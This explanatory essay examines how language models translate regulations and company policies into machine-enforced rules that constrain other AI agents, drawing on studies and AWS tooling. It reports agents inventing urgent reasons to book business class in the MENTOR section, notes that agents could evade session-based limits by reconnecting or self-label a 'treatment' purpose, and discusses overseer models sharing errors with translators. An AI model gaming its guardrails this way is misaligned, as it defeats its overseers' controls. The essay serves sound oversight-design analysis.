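# Risks of letting AI systems translate regulation into the rules that constrain other AI

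## From written regulation to a rule that constrains an AI system

Organisations have to keep the AI systems they use within the law and their own policies, which are written in ordinary prose. Before conventional software can apply a requirement, somebody has to rewrite it as code, and for decades lawyers and programmers have done this by hand. Some organisations now give the job to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read and write both language and code. The model turns the regulation or policy into a rule that constrains another AI system.

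AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already sells this kind of translation as a service, which it launched in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A customer's staff describe in plain English what an AI system may do, and the service converts the description into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. Software then checks each of the AI system's requests against those rules before allowing it. A mistake in the conversion can therefore do more damage than a mistake in a summary, because it affects every request, whether or not anybody has read the rule closely.

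### The chain and its three roles

The path from a law to a constrained system has four steps: the regulation, its interpretation, the machine rule, and enforcement while the system runs. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) follows all four steps using the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US federal regulation on health information. The regulation in this example is a provision that restricts the use of genetic information in underwriting, which is deciding whom to insure and at what price.

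Next, somebody has to interpret the ban by settling whom it binds, what counts as underwriting, which exceptions apply and what evidence would reveal a breach. The study compared how two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, did this. The models filled in a fixed form for each rule, with slots for the people bound, the type of data, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the source passage. The researchers then coded three of the resulting rules for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The coded version is the machine rule, meaning the translated rule in the form that software enforces, which may be code, logic or an instruction to a model. The researchers enforced the rules by running these checks on an AI assistant's replies.

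Interpretation is the easiest step to overlook because a language model interprets the regulation and writes the rule in a single pass. A programmer who is unsure whether a clause covers contractors can ask a lawyer, which leaves a record of the question. A model may resolve the same doubt without leaving any record except the rule.

This chain involves three systems. The translator is the language model that reads the regulation and writes the machine rule. The overseer is the program or model that applies the rule. The overseen system is the AI whose actions or outputs the rule constrains. In the HIPAA example, the extraction model was the translator, the NeMo checks were the overseer, and the assistant was the overseen system.

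The model that writes a rule, the model that applies it and the model subject to it need not be different. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built rules for a human-resources application from a company's internal design documents rather than from law. Of the four models they tried as translators, OpenAI's o1 did best. It found 53% of the rules that security engineers had marked in the human-resources documents, against 18% for the next model. Of the three models they tried as overseers, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. An organisation that picked the top scorer for each role would therefore have used OpenAI models for both. If its human-resources assistant had also run on GPT-4o, one family of models would have written the rules, applied them and been subject to them. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and Kholkar and Ahuja put more work into their prompts for GPT models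 than for the others, which may explain part of the lead. But choosing the best performer for each role is an ordinary way to buy software, and it can easily end with one supplier.

### Agents, guardrails, policy engines and judges

The overseen system is often an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as sending a message, opening a customer record or issuing a refund. The language model inside an agent only produces text that requests an action, and ordinary software carries out the request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the control between the request and the action. It argues that a model should not be responsible for enforcing its own limits, because a hostile message can cause a model to ignore its instructions.

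A guardrail is a check that can block or change an AI system's action or output while the system is running. Two quite different kinds of overseer can do the checking.

A policy engine is conventional software that allows or denies each requested action according to written rules. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes a widely used engine that receives a structured description of a request from a program and returns a decision, which the program is responsible for acting on. AWS's service puts its engine in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every request that no rule permits. Some rules depend only on the current request, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported that rules in Dogwood, a newer language, can also depend on what the agent did earlier.

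AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example of this translation for an imagined bank. The bank's written policy allows refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, and only up to $2,500. The translator turns this into a permission with two conditions, one on the time and one on the "amount" field of the refund request. The rule compares numbers without units, so the tool has to use the same units as the policy. If the tool used cents, the limit would be $25. The rule would still run without any warning and look right to anyone comparing it with the policy, which makes this kind of mistake a silent error.

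An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model that scores or approves a model's output. With a judge, the machine rule can stay close to plain English. Kholkar and Ahuja put the rules into a prompt with examples of compliant and violating messages. The judge returned a verdict and a short reason, which ordinary software turned into "allow", "block" or "alert". A judge can handle questions that comparing fields can't answer, such as whether a request relates to human resources, but it also makes more mistakes of its own. GPT-4o, the best judge in that study, classified about 70% of test cases correctly.

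AWS emphasizes that a policy engine always gives the same answer to the same request. This consistency is an advantage over a judge, but a policy engine applies a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one. Consistency therefore doesn't ensure fidelity, which is how closely a machine rule matches what the regulation requires.

### From the British Nationality Act to Rules as Code

People were turning statutes into programs long before language models existed. In the best-known early attempt, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), a team at Imperial College London encoded much of the 1981 act that defines who is a British citizen. They used Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of if-then rules and the computer works backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50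 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December, some 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a small computer. The team estimated that the complete act came to about 500 rules.

The first clause was easy to encode. Under it, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there, and the Prolog rule reads much like that sentence. Later clauses repeatedly required changes to rules already written. One clause applied only to people who had not gained citizenship under the first two, so the program had to record the section under which each person qualified, and when. Another allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married, which could change who legally counted as the father, so every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. Sergot and colleagues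 concluded that there was no alternative to trial and error when encoding existing legislation.

Their most instructive difficulty was with abandoned babies. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog, however, treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a straightforward Prolog version cannot prove that either of them qualified, so it concludes that neither did and fails to grant the citizenship that the act provides. The team worked around the problem, in part by having the program ask its user.

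They also met phrases such as "good character", which the act does not define. They assumed that the condition held and included it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Such an answer suits a program that advises a person. It suits a guardrail much less well, because a guardrail has to allow or block a request on the spot and cannot give a conditional answer, unless its designers send such cases to a human. Sergot and colleagues had also chosen an act that suited their approach. It was fairly self-contained, and when they began there were no court decisions on it to take into account.

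Government interest revived in 2018 with a New Zealand project named Better Rules, whose team coined the term Rules as Code. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, adopts Tim de Sousa's definition of the term: "the process of drafting rules in legislation, regulation, and policy" as code, in "machine-consumable" languages. A machine-consumable rule is one that software can calculate with, such as the eligibility test for a benefit. This is a stricter standard than machine-readable, which includes well-structured documents that a computer can process but not act on. In practice, Rules as Code also covers coding existing laws and maintaining the coded version alongside the ordinary text.

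Each bank, employer and agency now interprets the same law and codes its own version, and each version is another chance for an error or a different interpretation. The OECD's summary of the paper compares the lawyers and developers who do this work to modems. Under Rules as Code, the government would instead publish one official coded version itself, ideally drafted together with the text, and everyone else would connect their software to it.

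Translation by language models could instead increase the number of unofficial versions of a law. In 2020, according to the same summary, no tool could derive code from legal text automatically with complete accuracy, so a private translation took a lot of expert time. If a model can produce a passable one in an afternoon, every organisation that runs an agent can have its own.

### Why organisations want the translation automated

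Much of the demand for this translation comes from the way people write rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST state what should hold across many kinds of system, but do not specify the tests a particular system must pass. Policy engines and guardrail toolkits do not supply those tests. Datla and colleagues point out that these tools work only after an expert has converted the text into rules.

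Converting regulation by hand is slow and has to be repeated whenever the regulation or the system changes. Datla and colleagues estimate that it would take tens of hours of skilled work to convert four documents that their pipeline processed for about $20. The speed of AI agents adds to the pressure to automate. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* notes that an agent calls tools and opens data in milliseconds, too fast for a weekly review meeting to oversee. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard machine-readable file of an agent's permissions and duties, argues that without such a file an organisation governs its agents inconsistently and struggles to demonstrate compliance to a regulator.

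People also make mistakes in this translation, or at least disagree about it. To build an answer key, Datla and colleagues had two people annotate each passage independently. The pairs agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score fell to 0.63 on whom the rule applied to. Some of that disagreement probably comes from carelessness and some from ambiguity in the documents. The fair comparison for a language model is therefore with human translators, who also make errors, rather than with a perfect rule.

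### Three sources of risk

The simplest failure to describe is a wrong translation, where the text is clear but the machine rule departs from it. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers in the gold or platinum tier that is translated as requiring both tiers, a mistake that people and models both make. No customer can meet that condition, so an automatic logic check will catch it. But if the translator wrote 50 minutes where the policy specified 15, the rule would be logically consistent and would pass the same check. AWS acknowledges that validation cannot confirm that a rule matches what its author meant. More accurate models should make such errors rarer.

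A disputed text is a different problem, because there may be no agreed meaning for the translator to get right. The imagined bank's policy blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but it does not say whether failed attempts count towards the total. The translator counted every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. The bank can settle the matter by rewriting its policy, but a company translating a statute cannot rewrite the statute. General legal terms also leave it unsettled whether they apply to some cases, which legal theorists call open texture. A better model may notice ambiguity more often, but it would still lack the authority to resolve it.

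The remaining risk is in how the rules are checked. An organisation that distrusts its translator will often have a language model review the rules, as Datla and colleagues did with an LLM judge. Suppose the translator gets ten rules in a hundred wrong and the reviewer misses one wrong rule in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong rule gets through. But if the reviewer is the same model, or one that learned from much the same text, it may misread the same clauses in the same way. If it misses half of the wrong rules, five get through with its approval. This is called correlated failure, where two systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Measuring a low error rate for each model separately doesn't show how much their errors overlap.

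## How a model turns a regulation into enforced rules

Datla and colleagues published one of the most detailed accounts of this translation in December 2025. Their pipeline, Policy-to-Tests, converts a policy document into a file of structured rules. Engineers can turn these rules into code, logic or instructions for whichever overseer they use. Conventional software does the sorting and formatting, and language models do the steps that depend on meaning.

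### From a document to a list of rules

The pipeline first splits the document into passages, and the length of these passages affects the rules. Whole paragraphs worked best. Single sentences led to incomplete rules, because the words that limited a duty were often in a neighbouring sentence. When the researchers attached the neighbouring sentences to each one, the model tended to write the same rule several times.

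An optional filter then picks out passages that probably contain a duty or a ban. It looks for signs such as words of obligation, exceptions, deadlines and named parties, and gives definitions less weight. Filtering means the process uses fewer resources, but it can miss a duty that has none of these signs or that runs over several bullet points.

Next, a language model fills in the fixed form for each rule. An LLM judge reads the result and flags problems, such as a rule that binds nobody in particular or a requirement that conflicts with its own exception. A model then repairs the rule with as few edits as possible. Users can also run a logic solver to check for rules that require and forbid the same thing, or slightly reword the source passage to see whether the extracted rule changes.

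The pipeline then removes duplicates by comparing the rules' fields and merging rules with very similar meanings. In the study's example, from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, one extracted rule required providers to verify and document that other data would not suffice. Another required their processing records to explain why the sensitive data were necessary. Datla and colleagues treat the two as a single obligation. But a provider could carry out the check and leave the explanation out of its processing records, and an overseer with only the merged rule might not notice the omission.

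In the last steps, a model tags each rule as testable or not. A testable rule needs an objective pass-or-fail check and a source of evidence, such as logs, configuration files, or the AI system's inputs and outputs. If inputs and outputs would be enough to test the rule, a model also writes sample prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

### How closely the rules matched human versions

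The researchers compared the pipeline's output with rules that human annotators had written for the same documents.

| Document | Marked passages covered | Unique rules extracted | Rules tagged testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Field similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% of 20 | 51 | 33% | 0 | 0.24 |
| NIST AI risk framework | 71% of 33 | 117 | 44% | 7 | 0.26 |
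| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 76% of 43 | 77 | 86% | 31 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% of 71 | 140 | 75% | 7 | 0.30 |

A marked passage counts as covered if the pipeline wrote at least one rule that cites it, even if the rule is wrong. The pipeline covered 11 of the 20 marked passages in the EU AI Act. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 75%, so the gap between the Act and the other documents may be partly due to chance.

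The testability figures suggest a limit that a better translator would not remove. Only a third of the rules from the Act had a clear test, and an overseer could check none of them from an AI system's inputs and outputs. Articles 8–15 mostly set out how the company behind a high-risk system must manage risks, govern data and keep documentation, so much of the evidence of compliance is in the company's files. Across all four documents, 45 of 385 rules were testable from inputs and outputs, and 31 of those came from HIPAA.

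The study's abstract reports that the rules "closely match strong human baselines", which is a fair description of how well the pipeline found the right passages, but not of the rules it wrote from them. Field similarity measures how closely each slot in the form, such as the conditions or the requirement, resembles the human version, and the averages were between 0.24 and 0.30. Harmless differences in wording may explain some of the shortfall, and the averages may include passages for which the pipeline wrote no rule. But even if every such passage scored zero, the average for the covered ones would be at most about 0.44.

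Datla and colleagues also measured the effect of the judge and the repair step, apparently on the Microsoft standard alone, since the coverage figures fit its 71 passages. With GPT-5-mini as the translator, similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.66 for the people bound and from 0.54 to 0.56 for the requirement, but fell slightly, to 0.43, for the conditions under which a rule applies. With the older GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 89% to 80% and the similarity of the requirement fell from 0.40 to 0.27, although the researchers write that coverage rose for both models. They had two people annotate the rules but not the judge's comments, and relied on these before-and-after scores as evidence that the comments helped.

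### The HIPAA trial

The researchers tested whether enforcement changes behaviour, using the three HIPAA rules they had coded as guardrails. These rules banned the use of genetic information in underwriting, limited health information to permitted uses and required disclosure of payments for marketing. The researchers sent 60 prompts to an assistant with and without the guardrails. A third of the prompts were plain, a third used disguised wording and a third combined several elements. The guardrails cut violations from 34% to 5% overall. Most of the reduction came from the disguised prompts, where violations fell from 58% to 8%, and the combined ones, where they fell from 42% to 6%.

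This is good evidence that guardrails can enforce a rule once people have coded it, but much weaker evidence about translating the regulation into that rule. An LLM judge compared each reply with the structured rule rather than with HIPAA, so a reply could pass and still breach the regulation. The study doesn't report how often the guardrails blocked a legitimate reply, or name the models behind the assistant and the judge. It also doesn't explain how a group of 20 prompts produced a violation rate of 8%, when one prompt is 5% of the group. The rate may be an average over several runs.

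Across the whole study, models assessed the work of other models at five points:

- An LLM judge reviewed the extracted rules, and a model repaired them in response.
- A model that measures similarity of meaning determined which rules were duplicates.
- A model decided which rules were testable.
- A model scored most of the extracted fields against the human versions.
- An LLM judge decided whether the assistant's replies broke the HIPAA rules.

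People also labelled testability, which gives an independent check on that step. The reported accuracy of the model's tags equals coverage for all four documents, which would mean the model agreed with people on every passage it covered. That would be surprising, because the annotators' agreement score with each other on testability was only 0.76.

### Code that gives the same answer every time

A structured rule still has to be put into an enforceable form, which determines how much interpretation remains when the rule is applied. Code for a policy engine leaves the least. In AWS's service, software checks that each Cedar rule the translator drafts refers only to tools and inputs that exist, and a logical analysis looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. Errors go back to the model for correction. AWS reports that this loop "significantly improves"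 accuracy but gives no figure.

The output is a draft. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes it after seven days unless the customer turns it into a policy. Customers can also run a policy in a logging mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking anything.

Cedar applies the finished rule the same way each time, but the values it compares can come from an unreliable source. In one of AWS's examples, a discount depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from the customer's login credentials, which the agent can't alter, but the agent supplies the order size in its request. Cedar can check that this number is within the limit, but not that it is true.

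Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, adds rules about what an agent has already done. Its translator splits a document into separate rules and sorts them before translating any, setting aside those the language can't express so that they don't become code that runs without errors but enforces the wrong thing. AWS's examples include a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest, which is not a condition on any particular action, and a ban on weekend wire transfers, which Dogwood can't express because it can't look up the day of the week. The AWS customer receives the translated rules and a list of those set aside. For a regulation, that list may be more useful than the translated rules because it shows which duties the guardrail doesn't cover.

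Dogwood still gives the same answer to the same request with the same history, but rules about history are easier to get wrong. InfoQ described a $5,000 transfer cap that counted completed transfers instead of requested ones. An agent that sent three $2,000 transfers at once would exceed the cap, because none would have finished when the engine checked the others. The two versions of the rule differ by one word. Cedar's logical analysis software catches contradictions in simpler rules, but it can't examine rules about history.

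According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only events from the current session, going back at most 24 hours, and the program making the request supplies the session's ID. Starting a new session resets the count, so a model could translate a daily limit into a rule that looks accurate but that an agent can evade by reconnecting.

### Logic that depends on someone else's judgment

Logic can be as consistent as code and still leave the hard part of a rule undecided. In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that newer ones have since surpassed, to translate parts of the UK Highway Code for self-driving cars. The model wrote the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. A syntax checker sent errors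 back to the model.

Three reviewers assessed four of the translated rules. By majority vote, they judged three faithful to the source but only one correct after syntax checking. The model had fixed neither of the two errors the checker returned. Four rules are too few to estimate an error rate.

Rule 175 requires drivers to stop at the line unless the light is green. At amber they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. The model turned this into a duty to stop when the light is not green and a permission to go on at amber in those two situations. Neither rule takes priority, so at amber a car too close to the line to stop safely both must stop and may go on. Dal Pont and colleagues leave priorities and exceptions to future work.

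The translation also keeps the phrase about a collision as a single true-or-false condition. Prolog can't determine its value, so another part of the car would have to, perhaps from the car's speed, the road surface and the distance to the car behind. The logic would be the same for every car, but most of the legal judgment would happen in the component that supplies that value.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to translate company manuals, rather than law, into logical constraints on the order of an agent's actions and the details of each action. One manual for booking business trips requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and economy is full. The model, Claude Opus 5, is the newest translator in any of these studies.

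One copy of the model translated the manual into constraints, and another wrote sample sequences of actions and labelled each as compliant or not. Conventional software checked the constraints against the labels and returned any disagreements to the translator, which could then revise its constraints or contest the label by citing the manual. A third copy settled the remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that final agreement does not prove the constraints correct. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models as translators, which suggests that better models make fewer translation errors.

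While the agent runs, a smaller model converts free text into facts, and conventional software then applies the constraints to those facts. Given a request for a trip to Chicago, the model records the destination, the class of travel and whether the traveller has an urgent reason. Without a guardrail, agents in these experiments often tried to book business class by inventing an urgent reason. MENTOR makes this harder by taking the reason from the original request. But the smaller model still determines whether a sister's wedding is "urgent", and the software applies the constraints mechanically to its answer.

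The constraints improved compliance substantially, but not enough to satisfy a regulator. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. Across four test domains, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 21% to 62% of tasks without MENTOR and 40% to 77% with it. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, and in the retail domain their success rate rose only from 23% to 26%.

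Amazon's policy engine can now call a model in a similar way. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that policies could use Guardrails' detectors for hostile instructions and sensitive data. In AWS's example, a bank's written policy rejects any dispute filing that contains a Social Security number. The translated rule sends the text to a detector and blocks the filing if the detector's confidence is at least 0.2. The written policy didn't specify a threshold, so the translator used the default, which nobody at the bank chose. Most of the rule looks like ordinary code, but its effect depends on that threshold and the detector's score.

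### Prompts and trained classifiers

When the machine rule is a prompt, nearly all of the interpretation happens when a model applies it. Kholkar and Ahuja had a model find rules in design documents and sort them into four groups, covering acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. A second model checked each rule. The rules then went into separate prompts for screening inputs and outputs, and security engineers could approve, reject or edit these prompts.

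The best translator, o1, found about half of the marked rules for the human-resources application but only 19% for a second one, used by a security team. The engineers still approved the prompts for both after minimal changes. The prompts may have been adequate without the missing rules, but it is also easy to overlook omissions in a sensible list of rules.

How a regulation is interpreted depends partly on which model acts as the overseer. GPT-4o got about 70% of the test cases right, while Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, got between 32% and 42%. An organisation that replaces its overseer to save money therefore changes its rules in practice, even if the prompt stays the same. The classifications can also be odd. In one of the study's illustrations, the guardrail blocks a message containing a street address because it counts as personal data, but allows a message containing an email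 address because it counts as anonymised.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, are trained on data generated from written rules. A "constitution" describes which content to allow and which to block, a language model generates many examples of both, and developers train a classifier on them. The classifier will usually score the same text the same way. But developers can't identify which part of it implements a particular rule, and its treatment of unfamiliar cases depends on what it learned from the examples. Changing a rule generally requires generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

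### Encoding HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that opens patient records and books appointments. One Cedar rule lets patients open only the record whose ID matches their login. Another is meant to allow searches for appointment slots only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. The published code blocks a search when the hour is below 9 or above 21. The hour is 21 until 10 p.m., so the rule allows searches for almost an hour too long. It also checks the time of the search rather than the time of the appointment, so it would not limit patients to daytime appointments if the clinic wanted that.

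HIPAA has a much harder requirement for such an agent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose of a use, disclosure or request. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) lists six exceptions. A hospital writing a real rule would need the current text, but these editions are enough to show the difficulty. The simplified Cedar sketch below covers the standard and all six exceptions for an agent that only books appointments.

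```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"HandlePatientData", resource)
unless {
  // The minimum necessary for booking an appointment
  ["name", "birth_date", "phone", "visit_type", "referral"]
    .containsAll(context.input.fields)

  // (i) Disclosure to, or request by, a care provider for treatment
  || (["disclosure", "request"].contains(context.activity)
      && context.receiverIsProvider
      && context.purpose == "treatment")

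  // Exceptions for uses and disclosures, but not requests
  || (["use", "disclosure"].contains(context.activity)
      && (context.receiver == context.patient  // (ii) to the patient
          || context.authorizationOnFile       // (iii) authorization
          || context.requiredByLaw             // (v) required by law
          || context.requiredByHipaa))         // (vi) HIPAA compliance

  // (iv) Disclosure to the Secretary of Health and Human Services
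  || (context.activity == "disclosure"
      && context.receiver == "HHS_SECRETARY")
};
```

The code blocks a request unless one of the conditions holds. Meeting a condition only lifts this standard's limit on how much information the hospital may handle, and other rules still have to allow the request. A translator that wrote each exception as a "permit" would allow a request just because this limit doesn't apply to it.

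| Words in the regulation | In the code | Exact condition or stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| "use, disclosure, or request" | Three values of `activity` | Exact |
| "to the individual" | Receiver matches patient | Exact for the patient, but no way to represent a parent |
| "health care provider" | `receiverIsProvider` | Exact if the hospital keeps a reliable register |
| "to the Secretary" | Receiver's name | Exact for the receiver, but omits the procedure that the exception refers to |
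| "authorization" | A form on file | Stand-in, because the form may not cover this disclosure |
| "for treatment" | A purpose label | Stand-in |
| "required by law", "required for compliance" | Yes-or-no flags | Stand-ins for a legal judgment |
| "minimum necessary", "intended purpose" | A list of five fields | Stand-in |
| "reasonable efforts" | Nothing | A fixed limit replaces it |

Most of the regulation's meaning is in the list of five fields, but the quoted standard doesn't specify what belongs on it. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of current regulations, a hospital must identify which classes of staff need access to health information and which categories of information each class needs. A translator that made up the list would be making the hospital's decision. The hospital would also have to decide which class of staff the agent resembles, because the provision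 refers to people in its workforce.

A fixed list will sometimes be wrong even if the hospital writes it carefully. To book an MRI scan, the agent may need to check whether the patient has a pacemaker, and the code would block that question. The hospital could write a separate list for each type of appointment, which keeps the answers consistent but takes work to maintain. Or it could use an LLM judge to decide whether a field is necessary for a given booking. The judge would handle unusual cases better, but it would interpret "minimum necessary" anew each time.

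The labels also need a trustworthy source. If the agent fills in the purpose itself, it can satisfy part of the first exception by writing "treatment", much as MENTOR's unguarded agents invented urgent reasons. The hospital's software should set the purpose from the task that a staff member or patient started. Even with reliable labels, a person must review some requests. HHS, the US health department, requires hospitals to review non-routine disclosures individually, and a policy engine can only block such a disclosure until someone has reviewed it.

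The treatment exception is probably the easiest part of the rule to get wrong. It covers disclosures to a care provider and requests by one, but not uses. Opening a chart within the hospital is a use, so the limit still applies to staff who open a chart to treat the patient. If a translator left out the line that checks the type of activity, the shorter code would read naturally as "the limit does not apply to treatment" and would pass the checks on tool names and impossible conditions. The agent could then open a patient's complete chart for a provider whenever the purpose label was "treatment".

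## What models drop, narrow or add when they translate law

Models do make mistakes like the missing line in the HIPAA example. Zin, Wehnert and colleagues (2026) collected errors of this kind in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, from a model's translation of Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation.

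The researchers used one long prompt to instruct a customised version of ChatGPT-5 to find related provisions, combine them into a detailed rule, restate that rule in if-then form and write it as a Prolog program. Legal experts then compared the if-then rules with the GDPR and a professional commentary, and other specialists checked the code.

The study, published in January 2026, covers one article, one prompt and one model and gives no error rate, so an organisation can't use it to estimate how often to expect mistakes. It is still unusually informative because the lawyers explained what was wrong with particular rules instead of only scoring them.

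### Dropped qualifiers

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. Article 7(4) requires whoever judges this to take "utmost account" of whether, among other things, a service depends on consent to processing that the service doesn't need, such as a torch app that refuses to work unless it can read the user's contacts. The model's version treats any consent with such a condition as not freely given.

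The model's rule is stricter than the law in one way and looser in another. The article makes the condition something to weigh, and the lawyers point out that it can be present to a greater or lesser degree, so consent may sometimes be free despite it. The rule would reject that valid consent. But the model also dropped "inter alia", and with it every other reason why consent might not be free. An overseer with only this test would accept the consent of an employee who agreed for fear of being sacked.

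A second lost qualifier concerns contracts. Article 6(1)(b) allows processing before a contract exists, but only for steps that the person has requested. One of the model's supporting rules stated that processing is unlawful if it is not necessary for performing or entering a contract. That is true, but it omits the condition that the person must have requested the steps. If an overseer enforced only this rule, an insurer could gather data on people who had never asked it for a quote.

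### Narrowed terms and added conditions

Article 6(1)(d) allows processing that protects someone's "vital interests". The model restricted these to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The lawyers objected that private property can also be a vital interest, so the rule would block some lawful processing.

This example is less clear-cut than the others. The prompt told the model to consult the recitals, and Recital 46, part of the GDPR's introduction, describes the ground in terms of an interest "essential for the life" of a person. The model may have used a defensible narrow reading where the reviewers preferred a broader one. Either way, anyone who saw only the finished rule would not know there was a choice of readings.

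The model also added a phrase that does not appear in Article 6(3). The article recognises only legal obligations that come from EU law or the law of a member state. The model's version excluded obligations under other countries' laws "without an EU legal mandate", which suggests that a foreign obligation could count if it had such a mandate. The added phrase therefore makes the rule more permissive.

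The model also added correct law in the wrong place. The GDPR's general principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, apply to all processing. Zin and colleagues found that the model had made compliance with them a condition of the contract ground but had not done so consistently elsewhere. Unlike a lawyer, who would know that the principles apply anyway, a program would apply them only where the code mentions them.

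### Missed cross-references

When the model translated the consent ground, it found the GDPR's definition of consent and its provisions on children and sensitive data, but missed Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 49, which covers some transfers of data outside the EU. Both can require explicit consent, a higher standard than ordinary consent. An overseer using the model's rules might therefore let a lender's agent reject applicants automatically based on consent that was not explicit.

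The model also included three of the conditions in Article 7 but omitted a fourth, that a request for consent must be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters. When the researchers reran the same prompt on the same text, the list of related provisions sometimes changed slightly. The model always found the most directly relevant provisions, and those it missed were connected by subject matter more than by an explicit reference.

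When a missing provision contains a fact that the code needs, the model may fill in the wrong one. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models translate French rules about tax, wages and benefits into Catala, a programming language designed for tax law. They compared the results with code that lawyers and programmers had published. One passage set the minimum wage in Mayotte, a French overseas territory, at €8.70 an hour but did not say when the rate applied. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that the researchers had trained further on Catala, put January to April 2023, while the official code has May to December.

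### Exceptions, negations and degrees of duty

Legal drafters often state a rule and then add exceptions. In another of these French provisions, housing aid is not payable if the household lets part of the home to someone else, unless that person is under 30 or is an elderly or disabled adult with a particular kind of contract. The model tried to fit everything into one condition instead of writing the exception as a separate rule. It also added a start date that was not in the text. The resulting code was invalid, so nobody could have run it by mistake.

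Negating a whole if-then statement causes a subtler problem, which Bianca Steffes and Diogo Sasdelli discuss in "Catch the Platypus!", a paper in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025). A lawyer would take "It is not the case that if a shop has a licence, it may sell fireworks to children" to mean that a licence isn't enough. In classical logic, however, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A literal translation therefore asserts that the shop has a licence, and a program could use that invented fact in other rules.

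Regulations also separate duties from recommendations and permissions, often by a single word. Under Rule H2 of the UK Highway Code, drivers "must" give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing, but "should" give way to people waiting to cross a side road into which the driver is turning. "Must" marks a legal requirement. Ignoring a "should" is not an offence in itself, although a court may take it into account. If a translator wrote both as duties, a self-driving car's overseer would report legal breaches that had not happened. If it wrote both as advice, the car could ignore pedestrians on the crossing. Confusing "may" with "must" would be worse still. Rule 175 permits drivers to continue at an amber light when stopping might cause a collision, and the mistranslated rule would require them to continue. Zin and colleagues reported no errors of this type, and it isn't clear how often current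 models make them.

### Loud and silent errors

Whether anyone notices a translation error depends partly on whether the code still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives examples of both outcomes. The study appeared in August 2026 but used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Wiles asked the model to translate four English statements into a formal logic of obligations, written in the programming language Wolfram Language.

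In a warm-up example about driving, GPT-4 called a function named ValidLicenseQ, which does not exist. This was a loud error, because the code failed as soon as Wiles ran it. Three of the four translations that followed contained silent errors:

- **The tie rule.** Anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. The code that checked this returned "true" for everybody. Three of the four people in the test really did have to leave, so the results looked right. The fourth, Alice, was wearing a tie and was not blond, but the program ordered her out as well.
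- **The secretary rule.** When a manager has to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had written next to one test that no duty should arise because Dave was not a manager, and the program then imposed the duty anyway.
- **The satellite rule.** A satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. It would treat a satellite 400 km directly above the station as being in the same place.

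Wiles accepted all three translations at the time and found the errors only while preparing the paper. The wrong answers about Alice and Dave had been on the screen, next to code that looked sensible. Four statements in one session are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models should do better, but the model's age doesn't explain why Wiles missed the errors.

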